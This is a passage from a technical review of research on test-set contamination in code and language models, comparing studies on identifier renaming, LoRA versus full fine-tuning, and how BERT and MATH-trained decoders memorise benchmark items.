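| English to Python | 7.21 / 6.59 | 9.27 / 7.93 |
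| Java to English summary | 10.11 / 8.77 | 11.60 / 9.92 |
| Python to English summary | 7.50 / 6.55 | 7.21 / 6.41 |

The other three forms of contamination made no significant difference. In unpaired Java-to-C# translation, for example, LLaMA's BLEU was 66.93 on the originals and 65.73 on the renamed copies.

The repeated runs all used the same 100 functions, so they show that the models would probably do better on the originals if tested on those functions again, but not how much the gap would vary with a different set of 100.

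How often the models were trained on these functions is also uncertain. According to *LLaMA* (2023), training covered the GitHub data only 0.64 times on average, so the model may never have seen some of the "contaminated" items. Its gains would then understate the effect of contamination. StarCoder's Python gains may instead overstate it, because *StarCoder* (2023) reports that developers trained the base model for two further passes on Python to produce StarCoder. Its gain is larger for English to Python than for English to Java (17% against 7%), but for summaries the gain is larger for Java.

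### Whether renaming makes the items harder

All these gains depend on the renamed copies being as easy as the originals. Yang and colleagues had one person rename the identifiers and another check that code length and cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program, stayed the same. Renaming can't change the number of paths, so the complexity check can't detect difficulty caused by the names. Length did not stay the same in LLaMA's set of Java summaries, where the renamed functions are 11% longer on average and the reference summaries 7% longer.

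Names clearly affect model performance. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2022), renaming identifiers lowered older code models' scores by 8.9% on defect detection and 12.3% on program classification. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports double-digit drops for nearly all models when they had to predict the output of code with obscured names, though some of the drop may occur because the models no longer recognized code they had memorized. By contrast, *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) found that code models performed about equally well on contaminated and refactored code.

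None of these comparisons controlled what the models had seen. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *ALIAS*, using 111 tasks in TLA+, a language for specifying how concurrent systems behave. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on different halves of the tasks, so that each task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. On the new tasks, where memorization could not help, renaming still lowered the share of correct answers by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and by 1.3 points for Gemma 4 31B, though the confidence interval for Gemma includes zero.

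Bisharat and colleagues used random strings such as `Octvcq` as new names, while Yang and colleagues used ordinary words, which should do less harm. The scoring is a bigger concern because the TLA+ checker required exact names that the task description often left out. Under this checker, renaming cut Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 10.4 points, but the drop was only 3.1 points when Bisharat and colleagues graded the same answers by behaviour.

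BLEU has the same weakness. Suppose a model has to write the line `if (args.Count > 0)` from an English description that does not mention the variable's name. It outputs `args`, as most programmers would, and scores 100. If the variable is renamed `options` in the reference, the same correct answer scores 59.5, whether or not the original was in the model's training data. This problem hardly arises in code translation, because the input code contains the new names.

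The null results for the other forms of contamination are the best reply to this objection, because scores should have dropped there too if renaming made items harder in general. The unpaired results help little because they cover only translation, whereas the paired results cover only generation and summarisation. The output-only tests, which include generation from English, and the input-only tests, which include summarisation, are more relevant.

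Even there, the items differ from the paired ones. For output-only generation, the researchers wrote much longer descriptions themselves. LLaMA's Python descriptions average 206 tokens, against 51 in the paired tests, for functions that average 81 tokens, so the model had less to guess. For summarisation, the researchers renamed 14 to 19% of the code's tokens in the input-only tests, against 23 to 31% in the paired tests. The null results therefore make it unlikely that renaming explains the whole gain, but it could still explain a good part of it.

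Renaming can also hide the effect of memorisation. In the TLA+ experiment, training on a task raised Qwen's success rate by 7.6 points on the original version and by 4.2 on the renamed one, so more than half of the benefit remained after renaming. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), which uses renaming to look for memorisation in code models, warns that some memorised items may survive the change. Yang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their renamed copies are uncontaminated. The measured gains for LLaMA and StarCoder could therefore be too high or too low. Testing both versions on a comparable model that had seen neither would at least measure how much the new names themselves lower performance.

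## CodeT5 and UniXcoder designs under full and lightweight fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues found no significant contamination gap after heavy fine-tuning, but Hernández López and colleagues found gaps in fine-tuned models of other designs. They found a significant gap on two of four tasks after full fine-tuning, where it never exceeded 1.25 points, and on all four after LoRA or prefix tuning. They published the study in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in January 2025 and presented it that June at FSE, a software engineering conference. Yang and colleagues do not cite it, and write that nobody had yet explored paired contamination in models that go through fine-tuning.

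### How much of each benchmark CodeSearchNet contains

The team searched CodeSearchNet for copies of the items in five fine-tuning datasets. They used a tool by Allamanis (2018), who showed in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* that copies within a single dataset sometimes inflate scores by up to 100%. The tool ignores comments, collects the names and literal values in each function, and compares two functions by their Jaccard similarity:

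$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two functions count as near-duplicates if $J$ is at least 0.8 for their distinct names and values, and at least 0.7 when repeats also count. For example, if a function has ten distinct names, each used once, and a copy changes one of them, the two versions share 9 of 11 names, so $J$ is 0.82 and the tool finds the copy. If the copy changes two names, they share 8 of 12, so $J$ is 0.67 and the tool misses it. Renaming a single variable can also hide a copy if the variable occurs often enough.

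The tool can also match functions that do different things, because it ignores operators and word order. For example, it treats `if (args.Count > 0)` and `if (args.Count < 0)` as identical.

| Dataset | Task | Approximate size | Overlap, whole dataset | Overlap, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTrans | Java to C# | 12,000 pairs | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| Python-150 | Python summaries, code search | 92,000 pairs | 15.0% | 14.8% |
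| TL-CodeSum | Java summaries | 87,000 pairs | 13.8% | 13.6% |
| FunCom | Java summaries | 2 million pairs | under 5% | |
| BigCloneBench | Recognising duplicate code | 9,000 snippets | under 5% | |

These percentages apply only to CodeSearchNet. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with StarCoder's much larger pre-training data. Most had little overlap, with averages of 4.8% for Python, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. However, it found 55.7% of the BigCloneBench items it sampled in the data, and nearly all of those 508 items came from one repository, a copy of the search engine Elasticsearch. It also found all of QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with one bug each, because somebody had copied the benchmark to GitHub.

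The survey also shows how much automatic matching can overstate overlap. Its tool, which works differently from Allamanis's, flagged 6,691 pairs, but human annotators accepted only 1,950 as real duplicates. The CodeSearchNet percentages have not been checked this way, so some of the "contaminated" items may only resemble something in the corpus. That would make the measured gaps too small.

### Two corpora of 129,000 snippets

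Hernández López and colleagues pre-trained their own models on two corpora of Java and Python from CodeSearchNet, one with the overlapping snippets and the other with the same number of unrelated snippets. They used the design of CodeT5, an encoder-decoder, for translation and summaries, and that of UniXcoder, a 12-layer encoder, for code search. They made 20 passes over about 129,000 snippets in pre-training, so a snippet that appeared once in the corpus had 20 exposures, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

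They then fine-tuned the contaminated and clean models with ten random seeds each and scored them on contaminated items only. For code search, the model had to find the right function among 999 wrong ones. They had also removed duplicates between each dataset's training and test sets so that a model could not learn the test answers during fine-tuning.

CodeTrans shows why the clean model is necessary. An earlier version of the study had no clean model and compared the public CodeT5's scores on overlapping test items with its scores on the rest. The overlapping methods are easier, averaging 25 tokens against 40 for the others, with fewer branches. CodeT5 scored 20.0 BLEU points higher on them than on the rest, which could be mistaken for a large contamination effect, but the gap was 28.6 points for control models pre-trained only on English or not at all.

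### The gaps by fine-tuning method

The table gives each contamination gap in points, with the effect size in brackets. The effect size is the gap divided by the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs. An asterisk marks a significant gap.

| Task and score | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C#, BLEU | 0.14 (0.15) | 0.96* (1.08) | 11.25* (10.63) |
| Python summaries, BLEU | 0.17 (0.62) | 0.86* (4.42) | 1.19* (8.33) |
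| Java summaries, BLEU | 1.25* (2.94) | 0.75* (3.85) | 0.95* (6.00) |
| Python code search, mean reciprocal rank | 0.73* (1.89) | 1.22* (3.48) | 1.21* (3.01) |

All these gaps are small except the 11.25. In code search, moving the right function from second place to first adds 50 points to that search's score, so a gap of 1.22 is like making that move in about 2.4% of searches.

A small average gap in summary scores can come from a few summaries that the model has memorized exactly. If the reference summary for the Python function `round_if_near_integer` were "Return the value as an integer if it is very close to one", a model that had memorized it would output exactly that and score 100. A model that had forgotten it might output "Round numbers that are almost whole", a fair description that would score close to zero. The clean model scored about 14 on Java summaries after LoRA, so one or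 two memorized summaries per hundred would be enough to produce the 1.25-point gap.

On Java summaries, the effect size rises from 2.94 under full fine-tuning to 3.85 under LoRA even though the gap shrinks, because the LoRA runs vary less. A large effect size therefore does not mean a large gap, and the gap in points is what matters to someone reading a benchmark score.

Hernández López and colleagues conclude that lightweight fine-tuning makes the problem worse. For LoRA, their results support this less uniformly than the row of asterisks suggests. A significant gap under LoRA and a non-significant one under full fine-tuning can still be too close to tell apart. The following intervals, calculated from the reported gaps and effect sizes, compare the two directly:

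| Task | LoRA gap minus full fine-tuning gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | +0.82 | −0.3 to 2.0 |
| Python summaries | +0.69 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Java summaries | −0.50 | −0.9 to −0.1 |
| Python code search | +0.49 | 0.0 to 1.0 |

LoRA clearly enlarged the gap on Python summaries and probably did so in code search. The difference on Java-to-C# translation could be chance, and on Java summaries LoRA reduced the gap. That reduction seems not to be chance, because it also appears in the earlier version of the study with the public CodeT5-large, where the advantage on overlapping Java items fell from 1.44 points under full fine-tuning to 0.34 under LoRA and 0.31 under prefix tuning. One guess is that full fine-tuning helps the model use what it memorized on this dataset.

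Other work gives some reason to expect the general pattern. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that models trained on code or mathematics lose less of their earlier ability with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. However, losing a general ability is different from forgetting a particular test item. LoRA also does not guarantee that old knowledge survives, because the added matrices $BA$ can cancel something useful in the fixed matrix $W$. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) makes this point and adds that standard LoRA often causes severe forgetting.

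The advantage of full fine-tuning also applies only to contamination from pre-training. Wang and Li (2025) found in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* that when the sensitive items are in the fine-tuning data, LoRA memorises less of them than full fine-tuning does.

### An 11-point gap without any answers

The largest gap in the study is on CodeTrans, where the contaminated model scored 70.02 after prefix tuning and the clean one scored 58.77. For this task alone, the contaminated model had seen the inputs but not the answers, because CodeSearchNet has no C#, so it could not have been reciting the C# references.

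A better explanation is that the contaminated model had already learned the conventions of the projects in CodeTrans. All CodeTrans methods come from four projects, and about 2,700 of its Java methods, most of them in its training set, have near-duplicates in CodeSearchNet. A model exposed to them 20 times has learned the class names, common calls and coding style of Lucene and the other projects. Much of that carries over into C#, as in the Persian constructor.

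Prefix tuning freezes all the original weights, so a model that starts without this vocabulary has little chance to learn it. LoRA and full fine-tuning can teach it from thousands of examples, and with those methods both models did far better or the gap nearly vanished. The LoRA scores were 83.21 and 82.25.

If this explanation is right, the contaminated model should also be better at CodeTrans methods it has never seen, and much of the 11.25 points would be a real gain on this benchmark rather than inflation. Prefix-tuning both models and comparing them on the other three quarters of the CodeTrans test set, which neither model had seen, would give $G(U)$ and settle the question. Until somebody does this, the 11.25 points are poor evidence that contamination inflates translation scores by that much, and better evidence that prefix tuning preserves pre-training differences of any kind.

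### Training items in the corpus, and two pairs of models

The same doubt applies, more weakly, to the other tasks. The overlap percentages for the whole datasets correspond to roughly 2,700 items from CodeTrans, 13,800 from Python-150 and 12,000 from TL-CodeSum. These total about 28,500, close to the 29,000 overlapping snippets in the contaminated corpus. So the corpus includes training items as well as test items, and about one in seven of the contaminated model's fine-tuning examples had already appeared in its pre-training data.

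This is realistic, because a public corpus that contains part of a benchmark will usually contain some of its training data too. But the gap may then partly reflect familiarity with a dataset's style, such as how its programmers phrase their comments, which would also help a model on unseen items from the same dataset. A cleaner experiment would put the overlapping training items in both corpora and the test items in only one.

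Each condition appears to rest on a single pre-trained model, with the ten seeds varying only the fine-tuning, as may also be true of the RoBERTa and GPT-2 experiment. One pair of encoder-decoders would then account for all the translation and summary results, and one pair of encoders for code search. All 12 gaps in the table are positive, but they would come from only two independent comparisons. If contamination had no effect and each pair differed only by chance, both pairs would favour the contaminated model one time in four.

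Chance could even produce the difference between fine-tuning methods. Suppose the contaminated model happened to be slightly better after pre-training for reasons unrelated to the test items. Full fine-tuning would remove much of that lead, while LoRA and prefix tuning would preserve more of it, giving results similar to those in the table.

### Freezing layers one by one

The layer-freezing experiment partly answers these objections, at least for code search. Hernández López and colleagues froze the lowest layer of the contaminated and clean encoders and fine-tuned the rest. They then repeated this with the lowest two layers frozen, and so on up to 11 of the 12. The contamination gap tended to grow with the number of frozen layers, with a Pearson correlation of 0.76 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75.

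With only eleven settings, a 95% interval for the Pearson correlation is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.9. All eleven also start from the same two encoders, so a chance advantage from pre-training could produce this correlation too.

The more informative result comes from comparing seen and unseen test items within each model. As more layers were frozen, the contaminated encoder lost more on the unseen items than on the seen ones. The clean encoder showed no such pattern. This matters because inflation, $G(T) - G(U)$, can be rearranged into exactly these two comparisons:

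$$\big[S(M_{\text{contaminated}}, T) - S(M_{\text{contaminated}}, U)\big] - \big[S(M_{\text{clean}}, T) - S(M_{\text{clean}}, U)\big]$$

Freezing the encoder increased the contaminated model's lead on seen items but not on unseen ones, so inflation grew. An encoder that was better by luck, or simply familiar with the style of Python-150, should have kept its lead on both. Of the evidence in the study, this comes closest to showing that the model benefited from having seen those particular test items.

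### The same pattern in public models

Nobody outside the original teams can easily pre-train CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder again without the overlapping items, so these public encoders have no clean counterparts for comparison. The freezing experiment offers another way to check them for contamination. If freezing makes the scores on seen and unseen items diverge only in models that were pre-trained on the seen items, then the divergence is a sign of contamination. Hernández López and colleagues froze the layers of all three encoders and found the same divergence in each.

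Adding three models with different pre-training methods partly makes up for the single pre-training runs. The teams that developed them overlap, so the models are not fully independent, but chance is a less likely explanation when all three show the same drift. However, a function with a near-duplicate in CodeSearchNet probably comes from a project with many other functions there. Some of the advantage of a model trained on the full collection may therefore come from exposure to the rest of the project rather than to the function itself.

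Freezing a model's layers can also reveal memory that a normal test score does not show. In the earlier version of the study, the fully fine-tuned CodeBERT scored only 0.16 points higher on seen items than on unseen ones, which was not significantly more than the control models' 0.01. But CodeBERT showed the drift when its layers were frozen, so it had apparently kept some trace of the seen items, even though it got little or no benefit from them after full fine-tuning.

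The earlier version also compares fine-tuning methods on public models. These are the leads on seen over unseen items, in points:

| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, code search | 0.46 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| UniXcoder, code search | 0.86 | 2.21 | 1.31 |
| CodeT5-large, Python summaries | 0.34 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| CodeT5-large, Java summaries | 1.44 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

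UniXcoder's leads are probably larger than CodeBERT's because one of its pre-training tasks was to give related pieces of code similar vectors, with a training objective that closely resembles the one for code search. The lightweight results need some caution because the team compared them with full fine-tuning of the same model, not with control models tuned by LoRA or prefix tuning. If the seen items are easier for any model with few trainable parameters, part of the increase is unrelated to contamination.

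### Why RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed no gap

Most of the apparent conflict between the two studies disappears when only matching experiments are compared. Yang and colleagues did not test any lightweight method, so they have no results to compare with the LoRA and prefix-tuning gaps. For full fine-tuning, the studies share three benchmarks, since the code-docstring-corpus that Yang and colleagues used is also the source of Python-150. The table compares the gaps, with 95% intervals calculated from the reported figures. For Java to C#, it uses RoBERTa's input-only run because the contamination in the other study was also input-only.

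| Task | CodeT5 design, Hernández López and colleagues | RoBERTa, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 0.14 (−0.74 to 1.02) | −0.43 (−1.41 to 0.55) |
| Python summaries | 0.17 (−0.09 to 0.43) | 0.42 (−0.03 to 0.87) |
| Java summaries | 1.25 (0.85 to 1.65) | 0.38 (−0.38 to 1.14) |

The translation scores are BLEU on the left and CrystalBLEU on the right, so only their sign and rough size are comparable. Neither study found a significant gap on translation or Python summaries. RoBERTa had the larger of the two gaps on Python summaries, although Yang and colleagues reported a null result there.

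The studies' results differ mainly on Java summaries, partly because the studies differ in sensitivity. A study with ten runs on each side can reliably detect a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with about 1.8 for five runs. On this task, the smallest gap that Yang and colleagues could reliably detect was around 1.1 BLEU points. They would probably have missed the 0.75-point gap that LoRA produced in the other study, but they had a good chance of finding a gap of 1.25. The two estimates are also more than two standard errors apart, so the difference probably has causes besides chance.

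The pre-training tasks are the most likely cause. CodeT5's pre-training includes generating descriptions from code, and it trains the decoder too. RoBERTa's pre-training does neither, so CodeT5 can copy a memorised comment directly into its output, which RoBERTa can hardly do.

The contaminated items probably also affected the models more in the CodeT5 design. Hernández López and colleagues used batches half the size of those in the other study and an initial learning rate five times as high. In 20 passes, their models received about 160,000 updates, compared with 100,000 for the other study's Java models, and most of the CodeT5 updates were larger.

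Duplicates in TL-CodeSum may have masked an effect of contamination in RoBERTa. The other team removed copies of test items from the fine-tuning data, but Yang and colleagues do not mention doing so. If the benchmark contains many such copies, the contaminated and clean models both learned those answers in fine-tuning, so earlier exposure to them made no difference. RoBERTa's BLEU of about 39 on this benchmark, against about 14 for the CodeT5 design under LoRA, would fit this explanation, though other differences, such as the version of BLEU, could also account for some of the gap.

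The difference in pre-training tasks does not explain GPT-2's null result, which may still come from its heavy fine-tuning or its very low scores.

### Decoders and LoRA since then

Hernández López and colleagues studied only encoders and encoder-decoders, and proposed studying decoders such as StarCoder next. No later study seems to have compared contaminated and clean decoders after LoRA. This is an awkward omission because teams use LoRA most often on large decoders.

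*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that when StarCoder2 was given 100 tokens of a text from its pre-training data, the 15-billion-parameter model reproduced the continuation for 45.5% of the samples tested, and the 3-billion-parameter model did so for 38.9%. Much of the reproduced text came from licences and files that mainly hold data, and the rate for ordinary code and documentation was about 30%. These results don't show whether the model would exploit memorized text in a benchmark after fine-tuning.

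Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) ran the closest controlled experiment. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, they injected coding and mathematics problems into the continued pre-training of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, which are decoders with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They followed the models through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. The evidence on how LoRA affects pre-training contamination in code models still comes from small models and one research team.

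## Number of copies, timing and model size in BERT and in models trained on MATH

Both code experiments fine-tuned small models, and in both, an item that occurred once in the corpus received 20 exposures. Two studies outside code varied the number of copies and the model size, then fine-tuned the models. One used encoders and one-word labels, and the other used decoders and worked solutions to mathematics problems.

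### BERT and labelled film reviews

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, worked with BERT, the masked-token encoder on which RoBERTa is based. Their main dataset was SST-5, which consists of film review sentences with five labels, from very negative to very positive. They drew 1,000 sentences for fine-tuning and two test sets of 1,000 each. They then added a label after each sentence and mixed copies of the fine-tuning sentences and of one test set into 60 million tokens of English Wikipedia. An entry from the two-label version of the dataset reads "I love it! 1". This is paired contamination with a one-token answer. They trained BERT on the mixture for a single pass, so it saw each item once per copy.

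Magar and Schwartz took two measurements, where $T$ is the test set in the corpus and $U$ the unseen one:

$$\text{memorisation} = F(T) - F(U) \qquad\qquad \text{exploitation} = S(T) - S(U)$$

$F$ is the share of sentences for which the model, before fine-tuning, ranks the correct label highest when it fills in a blank after the sentence. $S$ is the model's ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning.

Magar and Schwartz split the test items at random, so exploitation estimates inflation directly, but the two groups can still differ by chance. With 1,000 sentences in each group and an accuracy of about 35%, the standard error of the difference is around two points. Averaging over ten fine-tuning runs does not reduce it because the sentences stay the same. An exploitation of one or two points could therefore be due to chance.

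### Exposures, and what fine-tuning rewarded

With 200 copies in the corpus, memorisation reached 60% and exploitation almost 40%. In a comparable run with 100 copies, the model got 34% of unseen sentences right, so exploitation of 40 points would mean it got about three in four seen sentences right. With 100 copies, exploitation was only 2 to 6%, even in the runs with little Wikipedia text, so most of the increase apparently came from the second hundred copies.

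At the usual masking rate, 200 copies give BERT about 30 chances to predict a label. When Magar and Schwartz kept 100 copies and hid the label more often, both measures rose. They also continued the pre-training of the public BERT to check whether copies or exposures matter:

| Copies | Passes | Exposures | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.07% |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 6.87% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.73% |

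Ten copies seen five times did nearly as much as fifty copies seen once, which supports counting exposures.

RoBERTa also learns from masked tokens, yet Yang and colleagues found no significant gap in it after fine-tuning. One reason may be that BERT's pre-training task was almost the same as the test, since filling in the masked token after a review amounts to classifying the review. BERT's fine-tuning was also much shorter. It made three passes over 1,000 sentences in batches of 8, or 375 updates, while RoBERTa's 50 passes over CodeTrans make about 16,000 updates if the batches had 32 examples, as in pre-training.

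The third difference is that BERT's pre-training corpus contained the labelled fine-tuning sentences as well as the test sentences. During fine-tuning, a memorised label was therefore a good guide to the right answer, and training could reward BERT for using it. Yang and colleagues injected only test items, so their fine-tuning offered no such reward. The BERT design is realistic because public benchmarks usually leak in full, but Magar and Schwartz did not test whether exploitation would be as high if only the test sentences had leaked.

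### Memorised labels that BERT did not use

With 100 copies of SST-5 and the amount of Wikipedia text increased to 600 million tokens, BERT-base showed 15% memorisation and less than 1% exploitation. Across the experiments, exploitation never occurred when memorisation was 10% or less, and did not always occur when it was higher. Detecting memorised items in a pre-trained model is therefore poor evidence that its fine-tuned score is too high.

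BERT-large memorised more than BERT-base on all three datasets and at almost every corpus size. Exploitation shrank in BERT-base as the researchers added Wikipedia text, but in BERT-large it first appeared at 300 million tokens and then grew to between 2 and 4%. These values are close to the two-point standard error and would be weak evidence from one dataset, but the trends were roughly the same on all three.

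Magar and Schwartz also put all the copies in the first, middle or last third of pre-training. Early insertion gave the highest exploitation, up to 17%, and late insertion gave none. Memorisation was highest with middle insertion. After early insertion it was lower than exploitation, so their gap-filling test must miss some of what a model has stored. Part of the timing effect comes from the learning rate, which normally falls during training, making late updates smaller. With a constant learning rate, late insertion raised both measures more than it did with a falling one.

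Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted texts, including test sets, at different phases in the pre-training of models with a billion parameters. They recommend placing sensitive data early, because a model can forget data it does not see again. This seems to contradict the BERT result, but the two are compatible. The *Hubble* runs lasted 100 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as long as BERT's, which left far more time for forgetting. The BERT result is therefore not a reason to expect early contamination to be the worst kind in a large model.

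Smaller pre-training batches also raised memorisation and exploitation, which reached 49% and 14% at a batch size of 2. Each item has more influence on its update in a smaller batch, but one pass through the data also makes more updates, 16 times as many with batches of 2 as with batches of 32. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

Exploitation also varied with the random seed used in fine-tuning. Of the three seeds with the highest exploitation, two were among the three with the worst accuracy on unseen sentences. A team that picks its fine-tuned model by its score on clean validation items, as Yang and colleagues did, may therefore tend to pick one that exploits less.

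### Up to 3,162 copies of MATH

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied long answers instead of labels in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, lists the paper under its earlier title, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions, whose 5,000 test items total about 1.4 million tokens. They pre-trained decoders of five sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. Each copy paired every problem with its solution in the same format as the later test.

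Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and added copies displaced web text. The test set therefore took up very different shares of the corpora, and some of them are enormous:

| Copies of the test set | Share of the 34M model's corpus | Share of the 344M model's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 21% | 2% |
| 316 | 65% | 6% |
| 3,162 | more than the whole corpus | 64% |

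In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 100 copies would make up 0.014%.

The main score was the share of problems with a correct final answer. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored close to the clean models, and at around 100 copies the score jumped to its ceiling. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed only their numbers, scores fell to the clean models' level of 0 to 0.04%, at most two problems in 5,000. The models had stored the solutions and could retrieve them only from the exact original text.

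They also measured the loss on the reference solutions, which is much more sensitive. For a problem $x$ with a solution of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The researchers computed the loss by feeding the model the true solution and recording the probability it gave to each next token. From the five model sizes, they estimated that an uncontaminated model's loss could never fall below 3.59, however much computing power was used. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 2.7% per token. A single copy of the test set in the training data took almost every model below this limit. The exact limit is not very reliable because it is extrapolated from very small models, but one copy clearly lowered the loss, while even ten copies barely changed the score.

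### Why fine-tuning can raise the loss

Schaeffer and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems. For models pre-trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, this lowered the test loss, as training on similar problems should. At 10 copies it had no effect, and above 10 it raised the loss.

Good training can make a contaminated model worse on the test set because recall and skill contribute to the same loss. With invented numbers:

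| | Loss on test problems, before → after | Loss on new problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 3.0 → 2.2 | 3.0 → 2.2 |
| Contaminated model | 0.1 → 1.0 | 3.0 → 2.2 |

Both models learn the same amount of mathematics, as measured on the new problems. The contaminated model starts with nearly perfect recall of the test problems, and fine-tuning weakens that recall by more than the new skill can offset. The contamination gap shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2, partly because the contaminated model forgets test problems and partly because the other model learns to solve them.

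The researchers looked for the learning directly by measuring the loss on the altered problems with new numbers. Fine-tuning lowered this loss in 14 of 17 conditions, by up to 2.8. They conclude that contaminated models learn to generalise while forgetting the test set.

That is probably right, but forgetting alone could produce some of the improvement. Suppose a memorised solution contains a 12 where the altered version has a 15. A model that recites the original might give the 15 a probability of 0.0001, for a loss of 9.2 on that token. If fine-tuning weakens the memory and the probability rises to 0.01, the loss halves to 4.6, even though the model has learned no mathematics. Problems that share no wording with the test set would give cleaner evidence.

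The result also concerns loss rather than answers. When the probability of a memorised token drops from 0.99 to 0.90, its loss rises tenfold, but a model that always writes its most probable token still writes the same token. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a fall in test accuracy after fine-tuning may be a welcome sign that contamination is fading. Their experiment makes this plausible but does not show it. Kocyigit and Yildirim found in larger models that task training can bring back a gap that further pre-training had hidden.

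Each combination of model size and number of copies was tested with one training run. The overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance because it is steady across many combinations, but the crossover at 10 copies is approximate.

### More fresh data

The same researchers kept the number of copies fixed and added new text, training on up to 16 times as much in total. Loss on MATH fell for the clean models, which learned more from the web pages, but rose for the heavily contaminated ones. Extra data began to raise the loss at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at only 1 copy for the 93-million-parameter model, so the advantage from contamination was easier to dilute in the larger model.

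Because the copies were spread through the corpus, this tested dilution rather than the forgetting of text seen long before. Wei and colleagues found the same effect in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, which memorised a text better when it appeared in a corpus of 100 billion tokens than when it appeared equally often in one of 500 billion. *The Contamination Paradox*, an earlier workshop paper by some of the MATH researchers, explains the effect by proposing that memorisation of a test set depends on the model's capacity and on how much memorising the items would reduce its total training loss. That reduction is small when the items make up a small share of the corpus.

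Magar and Schwartz kept the ratio of contaminated to clean text at 1 to 10 while increasing the amount of both, and memorisation still rose. Judging how badly a benchmark has contaminated a corpus therefore requires the number of copies as well as the percentage of the text that is contaminated.

### GPT-2 on English tasks, without fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues write, incorrectly, that their result for fine-tuned models contradicts earlier work on English, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Jiang and colleagues never fine-tuned their models. They pre-trained GPT-2 models from scratch and scored them by prompting, for instance by adding "TL;DR:" after a news article to get a summary. Yang and colleagues also found clear gaps in the matching experiment in code, which tested GPT-2 under direct inference.

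The two studies also label contamination differently. Jiang and colleagues compared input texts alone with texts followed by the prompt and the answer. Yang and colleagues call the second kind output-only, but by their own definitions it is paired. These are the averages over three pre-training runs:

| Task and score | Clean | Input only | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage, word overlap (F1) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
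| News summaries, ROUGE-L | 16.44 | 17.91 | 19.49 |
| MMLU, multiple choice, accuracy | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |
| SST-2, two-label reviews, accuracy | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |

Paired contamination helped most on the two tasks where the model writes text. The small gains from inputs alone differ from the code results, though SQuAD inputs already contain the answer, which is a phrase from the passage. The last two rows show little. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, and 56% of the SST-2 reviews are positive, so a model could gain several points on SST-2 just by switching which label it favours.

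Jiang and colleagues also found that performance often rose with repetition up to about 10 copies and then declined, and at 20 copies it was sometimes below the clean model's. Neither BERT nor the models trained on MATH showed this decline, and the ROUGE scores in Jiang's own data kept rising. Because Jiang's models were so weak, the decline is a poor reason to expect many copies to be harmless.

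### From labels and answers to programs

The number of exposures should also matter for code models, because its effect follows from how training works and appears in some form in all of these experiments. The curves should be similarly steep for code. The 20 exposures in the code studies are near the low end of these curves, where BERT exploited the contamination only slightly and the MATH models' scores had barely changed.

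The influence of batch size and learning rate probably carries over too, so both may have contributed to the significant gap on Java summaries in the CodeT5 experiment.

The closest evidence on model size comes from translation between human languages. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) compares how models of 1 and 8 billion parameters translate after pre-training on test sentences. Including source sentences together with their translations raised the average BLEU score over 13 language directions by 3.4 points in the smaller model and 8.0 in the larger. In the larger model, source sentences alone changed the average by −0.2 points and translations alone by 0.5, much the same pattern as Yang and colleagues found in code. Findings from models of a hundred million parameters may therefore understate the effect in the models that programmers use now.

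BERT's 40% is a different matter. To exploit a memorised label, a model only has to favour one of five tokens, while a memorised function requires the right token dozens or hundreds of times in a row. If a model samples its output and gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it completes a 60-token function without a slip 55% of the time and a 600-token program 0.2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss usually falls along the solution, roughly as

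$$L_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

for the token in position $t$. If $E$ is near zero and $\alpha$ is above 1, the losses add up to a finite total, so the chance of finishing does not sink to zero however long the text is. They saw this only with many copies.

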